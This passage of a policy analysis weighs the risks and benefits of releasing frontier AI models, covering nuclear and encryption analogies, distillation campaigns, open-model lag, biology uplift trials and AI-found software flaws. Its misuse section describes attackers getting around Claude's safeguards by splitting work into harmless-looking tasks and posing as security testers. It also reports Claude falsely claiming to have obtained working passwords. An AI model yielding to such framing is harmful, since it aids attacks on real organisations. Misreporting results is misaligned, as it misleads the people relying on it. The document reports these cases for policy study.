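Only nine states have nuclear weapons, which Allison and Herzog credit to a robust nonproliferation system. AI development, by contrast, is mainly private. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. Far fewer companies compete at the frontier, so fewer would have to cooperate than that count suggests. But these companies have a commercial reason to let the public use their products, which no nuclear state has ever had for its weapons. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues warn in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting who gets a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

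The world also agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous after seeing what they did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and experts disagree about whether one is likely. Even with agreement about the nuclear danger, *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, from the German research centre Käte Hamburger Kolleg, concludes that states adopted the rules they were willing to accept rather than the most foolproof ones. Companies and governments are likely to bargain over AI in the same way, so a company cannot assume that a rule will exist by the time its model is ready.

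### Hatz's review of the analogy

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University studied how researchers use the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language works, screened their titles, abstracts and introductions, and then checked the reference lists of the works she had chosen. She kept 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, explicitly drew on the nuclear case, made recommendations, and engaged enough with nuclear history or theory.

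One researcher sorted comparisons between AI and nuclear technology into four problem areas. The first is the early years of a transformative technology, which includes the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The second is international security and strategy, and the third is institutions and agreements, including the much-discussed idea of an "IAEA for AI". The fourth and newest group of comparisons draws lessons from nuclear power for domestic safety rules.

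Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even if the two technologies are not very similar. It gives researchers a vocabulary for discussing rivalry and deterrence, and it also provides warnings. For instance, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that even extreme secrecy would not keep key AI ideas from rivals for long. Researchers can also propose ambitious plans for AI without sounding absurd, because statesmen once seriously discussed an equally ambitious plan, international control of atomic energy.

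This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it gives little support for using the analogy to argue against a particular release. If similarities count as lessons in what to copy and differences as lessons in what to avoid, no finding could show that the comparison is poor. The sample also leans towards people who find the comparison worthwhile, because it includes only works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. None of the four areas is about a company deciding whether to sell. The nearest lesson comes from nuclear safety regulation, where an operator has to demonstrate that certain risks stay below a set threshold. Applied to AI, that rule would require a company to show that a release was safe enough, instead of requiring critics to show that it was dangerous.

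### The case for nonproliferation

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, is the best-known case for treating the spread of AI like that of nuclear weapons. They fear that widely available AI systems that can do the work of hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They want governments to track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, and developers to protect model weights from theft. They also want safeguards on the models, including "know your customer" checks, in which a provider verifies who a customer is before allowing sensitive uses. They think a capability's spread can't be reversed once someone has released the model's weights.

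The argument is strongest where attackers have a lasting advantage. Operators of power grids and water systems can take years to install a software fix, and a new virus could spread around the world before a vaccine was ready. In such cases, giving attackers and defenders the same model on the same day still favours the attackers. Nuclear suppliers face a similar problem, because one customer who misuses the product could do more harm than all the peaceful customers could prevent.

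This approach leaves considerable room for commercial release. A company could sell hosted access to a powerful model while checking its customers and blocking the most dangerous requests, but it could not publish the weights of a model that gave novices serious help with a pathogen.

O'Keefe proposes an international bargain modelled on Atoms for Peace. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with poorer countries, and keep non-members from undercutting either commitment. They could deny non-members advanced chips, cloud computing and the weights of risky models. The scheme would not cover models without dangerous capabilities, and companies could still deploy many of the others with ordinary safeguards. The United States and its allies can offer such a bargain because, by his figures, they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

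O'Keefe also sees the weakness that India exposed in 1974. A country could accept shared chips or weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Subsidised access to deployed models, one of the possible benefits he lists, avoids this problem because the supplier can end it. But the risk of being cut off might lead poorer countries to prefer a capability of their own. He accepts that chips are an imperfect match for highly enriched uranium, since they have far more harmless uses, and that nuclear inspection took decades to develop.

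### The case for resilience

Kahn and Horowitz reply that nonproliferation is in effect an export cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Smugglers have taken advanced chips to China despite strict controls, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. Better algorithms can also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. But Kahn and Horowitz accept that export controls give the controlling country some time. O'Keefe's scheme could be useful during that time, though its leverage would weaken once others had their own supply.

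In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce and dangerous to rely on. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to watch more and more people to achieve the same effect. The restrictions would also leave a few companies in control of the market. If thousands of products relied on the same model, one flaw in it could expose them all, as worms once spread through computers that ran Microsoft Windows. And if someone leaked the model's weights, a society that had counted on keeping them secret would have few other defences.

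They recommend resilience, which means improving society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, pay researchers who report software flaws, and help hospitals and schools test their systems. These measures work regardless of which AI model an attacker uses, or whether he uses AI at all.

Advocates of restriction can answer that much of this protection does not yet exist. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming" and say that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. A company that publishes a dangerous model today cannot justify it by pointing to defences that a legislature should have paid for, because hospitals will still be running their old software when the model is released.

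Restricting a model does not update the hospital's software either, so a six-month delay achieves very little if defenders do not use the time to upgrade their systems. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep models from bad actors may divert money and attention from upgrading vulnerable systems, while concentrating power in a few companies and American agencies.

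Toner offers a way to combine the two approaches. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". The buffer gives governments and companies time to prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Toner admits that it may be too short if AI advances very quickly, and that someone may find a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

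The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation buys time to build resilience, although Toner reads them as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely. Kapoor and Narayanan think that evaluating models before deployment could help if it gives defenders a head start. They put the gap between the frontier and publicly available models at a few months at most, which makes permanent restriction a poor plan but would still let defenders fix many of the worst flaws first.

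A deeper disagreement concerns AI that might escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that open releases might make one harder to control. But they think this possibility is too speculative to justify restrictions that would make other risks worse. Toner says her argument covers only misuse, because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none adapting to machines smarter than themselves. Anyone who thinks loss of control is likely therefore still has a reason to restrict releases, which the case for resilience does not address.

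### Encryption in the 1990s

The American government once treated encryption software as a weapon. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and officials feared that criminals and foreign governments would use it to hide their communications. In the 1990s the government restricted exports and proposed that companies design their encryption so that officials could read private messages. It also investigated Phil Zimmermann, a programmer whose free encryption program, PGP, had spread abroad over the internet. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts to show how hard it was to keep such knowledge inside a country.

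Court rulings and government policy changes eventually removed most of the restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online banking and shopping. The controls also did lasting damage. Because of them, American companies had sold deliberately weakened encryption abroad, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

If AI is like encryption, companies should release it early and widely. Controls would burden honest users without stopping determined ones, and the public would lose a technology that protects it. This prediction is most plausible for tools that help people secure their own systems. It is much less plausible for a model that writes exploits, because such a model gives its user new ways to attack others, while encryption mainly protects information. A frontier model is also far larger than the encryption code that people printed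 on T-shirts, and a company that offers it only through its own servers can still restrict its use, which Zimmermann could not do once he had released his program. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, advises caution about governing AI the way governments came to govern encryption.

### Dangerous pathogens

Vermeer suggests that the rules for genetic engineering may suit AI that is widely accessible but could do great harm. The most relevant part of that field is research on dangerous pathogens. Scientists study these pathogens to prepare for outbreaks, and laboratories take stricter precautions with the more dangerous ones. Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily.

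In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Only scientists and health officials who needed the full methods would get them, but nobody had a practical system for arranging this. In March 2012 the board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers, and both journals published that year. In 2014 the American government paused funding for some such experiments, then lifted the pause in 2017 after adopting a new review process.

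If AI is like pathogen research, the form of release should depend on the danger. Companies could sell most models to the public, while vetted users would get the most hazardous abilities under supervision and nobody would publish the weights. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing other parts of the system for regulating pathogen research. Companies would assess a model's risks in secure facilities before deployment, and the agency that authorises a laboratory would be separate from the one that can shut it down.

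Unlike the journals, AI companies can provide hosted access, which lets them give some users more access than others and withdraw it later. But governments have less power over these companies than they had over the flu researchers, because the American government could stop many flu experiments by withholding grants, and it does not fund most frontier models. A company that restricts its best model also turns away paying customers, whereas few people outside laboratories wanted the altered virus.

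## How does a commercial release pass capability on to rivals?

A company that sells hosted access to a model keeps the weights on its own servers, but rivals can still train their own models on the model's answers, buy access through middlemen, or use the product to write software faster. Capability could also spread through theft and independent research, even if the company sold nothing. The case for withholding a product therefore depends on how much of the spread comes from selling it.

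### Distillation

Suppose a laboratory wants its weak model to get better at fixing bugs. It writes 100,000 descriptions of bugs, sends them to a stronger hosted model and saves the replies, each with repaired code and an explanation. It then trains its own model to produce the same replies. If this works, the weaker model also improves on bugs it wasn't trained on, because it has learned how the stronger model approaches them. The laboratory does this without seeing the stronger model's weights or breaking into anything.

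Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model, a practice that providers forbid in their terms of service.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that distillation works best for a skill the copying laboratory has no good way to train on its own, where a little data from the leading model can bring a large gain. A strong model can also clean up training data or grade a weaker model's attempts.

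Distillation works much less well as a replacement for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training rewards the successes. The model has to generate these attempts itself, which takes most of the computing power. Answers bought from another model can supply practice tasks, but the laboratory still has to pay for that computing power. Lambert adds that answers from a good teacher model sometimes make the model trained on them worse, for reasons researchers struggle to predict.

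Distillation can spread part of a dangerous capability even if a public model's safeguards block every dangerous answer. The distiller cannot collect exploits from the model, but a student model trained on its answers to ordinary programming questions gets better at programming, and finding faults in code takes much of the same skill whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. The student also lacks the classifiers that screen requests to the public model, because those run on the provider's servers.

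### What the developers reported in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes the campaigns to the laboratories "with high confidence", based on account and network data that other companies confirmed in some cases. All three targeted Claude's abilities in coding, reasoning or using software tools. In June Anthropic wrote to two American senators about a larger campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists further counts that Anthropic published in September.

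| Disclosure | Company named | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Not stated |
| February | Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Not stated |
| February | MiniMax | More than 13 million | Not stated |
| June | Alibaba | More than 28.8 million, through almost 25,000 accounts | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
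| September | Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| September | Zhipu (Z.AI) | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September | Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so they cannot be added. Most of the traffic went to models below Anthropic's top tier. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), only one distillation case involved models of the Fable or Mythos class.

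The MiniMax campaign is the most direct evidence that a release can pass capability on to a rival. Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

In September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of making distillation the "core" of their strategy. They also wrote that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 went on sale in June and K3 appeared in July, so Moonshot would have had only a few weeks to collect and use the data.

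The advisory contains at least one error or imprecise description. It lists GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before any of those three came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they didn't say so.

On 30 September OpenAI reported a campaign to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the working a model does before it answers, which customers normally don't see. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the company dated the earliest activity to the first week of July. It linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

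The accused companies have said little. None of the three laboratories named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba did not immediately answer questions about the June letter. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's Ministry of Commerce, replying on the industry's behalf, called the American claims groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard.

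The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that does not answer the allegation that companies used fraudulent accounts to get around a ban. However, outsiders have only the accusers' descriptions of their own records. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and has long supported export controls against China, which gives it a reason to present their progress as derived from others' work.

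### How much does distillation contribute?

After the February disclosure, Lambert independently estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text), assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough to improve a model noticeably. Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of training, and Lambert thought ten times as much would be reasonable. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. He concluded that distillation was not "a crucial factor" in what these laboratories could do and doubted that anyone could measure how many months it had gained them.

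The September counts weaken that conclusion. DeepSeek's traffic in two weeks of July was about 80 times its February total. If Lambert's assumption about length is right, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But his assumption may be too high, since the American agencies wrote of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests much shorter exchanges. Volume is also a crude measure, because a laboratory has to work out which answers help.

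The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese development goes further than this evidence supports. Lambert points out that the Chinese laboratories' published research shows excellent systems for reinforcement learning, which distillation cannot supply. He sees distillation mainly as a way to get more computing power. A laboratory that cannot buy enough chips can pay for answers produced on someone else's chips, which is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of them. If he is right, cutting off the answers would slow these laboratories but not stop them, and would slow those with the fewest chips most.

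### Resellers and ordinary use

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Chinese laboratories reached it through services that resell access, and one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The American agencies describe a grey market of these resellers, which are known as "transfer stations". Resellers can serve anyone the provider would turn away, including criminals. Their customers can use a new model as soon as the reseller can, although safeguards still apply and the provider can close the accounts it finds.

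Rivals can also benefit from a product without training on its answers, because a model that speeds up AI development does so for any competitor with access. According to the agencies, MiniMax's engineers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and improve the company's own software.

Resale and distillation require hosted access. Providers can make both harder, and Anthropic has since added safeguards meant to reduce the data distillers can collect. Providers had limited help from the law, at least until the summer. American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale when Osmonbekov (2026) wrote *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

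### Revenue, competition and proof that it can be done

A successful product also pushes rivals to build their own. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate, its current sales projected over a year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion within months, according to the newsletter The Deep View (2026). Growth like that helps pay for the seller's next model and shows rivals and their investors how much a comparable model could earn. Any laboratory without one loses customers. Withholding a product would reduce this pressure, since the pressure comes from the sale. Nobody has measured by how much, and companies that already compete on many other products would be unlikely to stop.

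Even without a sale, announcing what an AI model can do shows rivals that the capability is possible. A laboratory risks spending a year on research that fails, and a competitor's success reduces that risk. Critics of laser enrichment worried that a profitable plant would have the same effect. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 what Mythos Preview could do, while keeping it off general sale, every other laboratory learned that a model could reach that level. Only secrecy could have prevented this, but it would also have kept the warning from the people who maintain vulnerable software.

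### Theft, staff and independent work

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its abilities and can run it without the provider's monitoring or classifiers. The weights exist whether or not the company sells anything, so withholding the product does not prevent theft. Withholding it may even encourage theft, because a government that cannot buy access has more reason to steal. Commercial hosting does add some risk, since serving millions of customers requires copies on more machines, sometimes in other companies' data centres. Weights can also leak when a company shares them only with selected people. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

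Employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them, and research papers make ideas available to everyone. A company can decide whether to publish its methods separately from whether to sell a product. Rivals can all learn from each other in these ways. American companies, for example, can learn from Chinese laboratories, which often publish both their weights and detailed accounts of their methods.

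Developing a frontier model independently takes skilled people, chips and time. Lambert judges that Chinese and American laboratories have similar access to talent and differ mainly in computing power. A laboratory with enough talent and computing power would eventually reach today's frontier without querying an American model.

DeepSeek-R1 shows how hard it is to tell these routes apart afterwards. In September 2024, OpenAI began selling a model that reasoned at length before answering, and R1 did something similar four months later. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning. But DeepSeek also knew by then that the approach worked, and it published a reinforcement learning method that others later used.

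### How far behind are open models?

The combined effect of the routes rivals use appears in how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured this lag for hacking skills in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

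AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. AISI also had each model attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model released seven months before it.

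The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at the network attack cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts would be little use if they all failed at the same step. Safeguards hardly interfered. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after AISI repeated the request a few times.

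AISI states several limits. It did not tune the open models for best performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Its simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, and there were too few of them for that comparison to be strong evidence. The results cover only hacking and do not indicate how soon open models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

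Other estimates are similar. In June the AISI official Andrew Strait put the gap at perhaps five to seven months, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used outside data to estimate a gap of four to eight months in general AI performance. At the end of September, less than six months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 rivals Mythos in hacking ability, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). The warning comes from a competitor, but if it is right, the larger jump in April did not produce a longer lead.

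The gap can be much smaller in other fields. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. Zhang reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

### Why the gap is not the delay

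An attacker's wait may differ from the five months between release dates. Commey defines the relevant moment as when a particular actor can first use an "adequate" substitute for a particular purpose. A model might be good enough to find software flaws but not to carry out an entire break-in, as GLM-5.2's different results on AISI's two tests suggest.

If a company starts selling a closed model in April and someone publishes an equally capable open model in September, the wait for those capabilities varies by user. A foreign laboratory that buys resold access in April doesn't wait, and neither does a gang that needs only the abilities of last year's open models. An extortion group with no servers might need until October to rent some and get the open model working. A small hospital that wants to check its own systems may have nobody who could set the model up, and could still be without it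 a year later. Whether withholding helps depends on who gets delayed, which an average would hide.

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February, so a gap counted from April leaves out six weeks in which the capability already existed and someone could have stolen it.

### Downloadable and usable

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, customers could at first use it only on hosted servers. Moonshot published the weights eleven days later. Anyone could then download K3, but very few people could run it themselves. Moonshot recommended at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. If each chip cost $30,000, the chips alone would cost nearly $2 million.

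Other open releases needed far less hardware. DeepSeek-R1 needed a server with several high-end chips, but DeepSeek also published smaller models distilled from it that could run on a home computer. OpenAI built gpt-oss-120b to run on a single data-centre chip. Almost anyone with modest technical skill who could download these models could also use them.

K3's hardware requirement is a weaker barrier than the purchase price suggests. At $3 per chip per hour, renting 64 chips would cost less than $200 an hour, which a criminal group could afford for a short attack. Other companies can also download the weights and sell hosted access to K3, so their customers need no chips. Those companies could monitor their users and refuse dangerous requests, but Moonshot cannot make them do so. The hardware requirement mostly holds back people with little money or skill, including many would-be attackers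 but also many people who look after small organisations' computers.

### What withholding a product would close

| Route | Does it depend on commercial release? | Effect of withholding the product |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Yes | Closed for that model |
| Resellers and use by rivals' engineers | Yes | Closed, unless vetted users pass access on |
| Revenue and competition | Mostly | Weaker |
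| Proof that the capability is possible | No; an announcement is enough | Open |
| Theft of weights | No | Open, with fewer copies to guard |
| Staff and published research | No | Open |
| Independent development | No | Open, but probably slower |

Withholding a model closes the cheap and fast routes, which matter most to laboratories that are short of chips and to people who could neither steal a model nor build one. A state with good spies can still steal the model, and one with a large supply of chips can still build its own. The two routes that close completely do so only for the withheld model. If another company sells one that is nearly as good, rivals can distil that instead, and Lambert notes that a skill which only one model has today is usually available from several within months. Withholding therefore denies rivals the most while the company is clearly ahead, and less as competitors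 catch up and sell their own models.

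## How much harm, and how much protection, does wider access bring?

Withholding a model from rivals and criminals also deprives everyone else of it, so it is worthwhile only if those rivals and criminals would have done serious harm with the model. Four kinds of evidence help in judging how much harm a release does.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled uplift trial | Whether people with the model do better at a set task than similar people without it | Whether the task resembles a real attack, and whether the participants resemble real attackers |
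| Capability test | What a model can do under test conditions | Whether people could get the released version to do the same |
| Recorded misuse | That someone has used a released model to do harm | How much misuse nobody noticed, and what the attacker could have done without the model |
| Change in harm rates | Whether attacks became more frequent or costly after a release | Whether the release caused the change |

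None of these studies directly measures the risk of a catastrophe. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use safer tasks and have to guess how the results apply to real weapons.

### Biology in the laboratory

In early 2025, AI models began to beat specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models. These tests did not show whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work, much of which depends on manual skill.

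The largest trial of this question ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

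Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

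The trial's result is fairly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. Participants also skipped some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The companies have since replaced the models several times.

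Beginners also struggled to get good help. The models often gave wrong advice on one of the tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

### Biology on a computer

Beginners gained much more when the whole task was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with AI outscored experts without AI on three of the four sets that the experts had attempted.

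The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so people who learn to use them better could gain more. Although the models had safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm. But the study was smaller than the laboratory trial and only partly randomised, since ten participants alternated between working with and without AI. A few people also found some of the test questions online.

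*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, also concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Both trials recruited novices, so they may have missed the people AI helps most.

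### Developers' own findings

Developers have acted on less evidence than these trials provide. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in 2025. Earlier trials of this kind sometimes had only eight to ten participants. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes similar decisions at several companies, which added safeguards because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make such weapons. Caution was sensible given that uncertainty, but the tests did not establish that the models would have helped.

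Most trials compare AI with the internet, so they do not measure the marginal risk of releasing one more model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that found no statistically significant difference between the company's open-weight model, Beam, and Moonshot's earlier open model, Kimi K3. A small trial can easily miss a real difference, so this is only weak evidence that Beam adds no risk. The comparison also uses K3's own risk as the baseline.

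Even a large uplift in the laboratory would not raise the risk of an outbreak in proportion, because an attacker also needs the intention, the materials and a way to avoid being caught. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future version of the laboratory trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The 2025 trial's estimate was far lower, at 1.4, but nobody has run a trial of the same size on the models of late 2026.

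### Software flaws found and fixed

The evidence on software is more direct, because researchers can test a model on programs that people use. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The developers have since fixed both.

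Anthropic reported that it and its Project Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Finding flaws had become much faster than fixing them. By that date Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, and the maintainers had fixed 75. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) covers flaws of every severity that its models, including some less capable than Mythos, have found in open-source software.

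| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. A more critical report from the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixes, based on the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. It says that Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings after the start of September but only 15 fixes. It also reports that the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

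These counts leave out much of the protection that Mythos has provided. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of VulnCheck's figures, points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco also find and repair flaws in their own software, and that none of those fixes appear in the public record. This internal work probably went faster than the publicly recorded work, but outsiders cannot check it.

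Anthropic's business customers also made quick progress with a publicly available model, using Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The code was their own, so they did not need to persuade an overworked volunteer to fix it. The figure comes from the seller and does not show how serious the flaws were, but it is the best evidence that selling a capable model widely protects people.

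Wider access thus helps most where organisations have staff who can repair their software. It helps much less where a few volunteers maintain code that millions of people use, unless they can use the model to fix flaws as well as find them. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. The computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can quickly turn such clues into working exploits, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). If he is right, a hospital that installs updates a month late is in more danger than it used to be, even though the software itself has improved.

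### Recorded misuse

Criminals and spies have already used released models in real attacks. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November 2025 it disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

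The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to work for a security company testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

Safeguards on hosted access did not stop a capable attacker from using the model in this campaign, but it is unclear how much the model added. A state-backed group already has skilled hackers and other tools, so without the model it might have attacked the same organisations more slowly or with more staff. Hosted access let Anthropic discover the campaign, close the accounts and warn the victims. Anthropic could have done none of this if the weights had been open, so records of misuse make hosted models look worse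 than open ones.

There is much less evidence that attacks have changed since the 2026 releases. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all entries published in the year to early November, and found that attackers had exploited two of them. The low number could mean that the fixes arrived in time, that attackers had easier targets, or that nobody noticed other attacks. The count doesn't cover flaws that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves.

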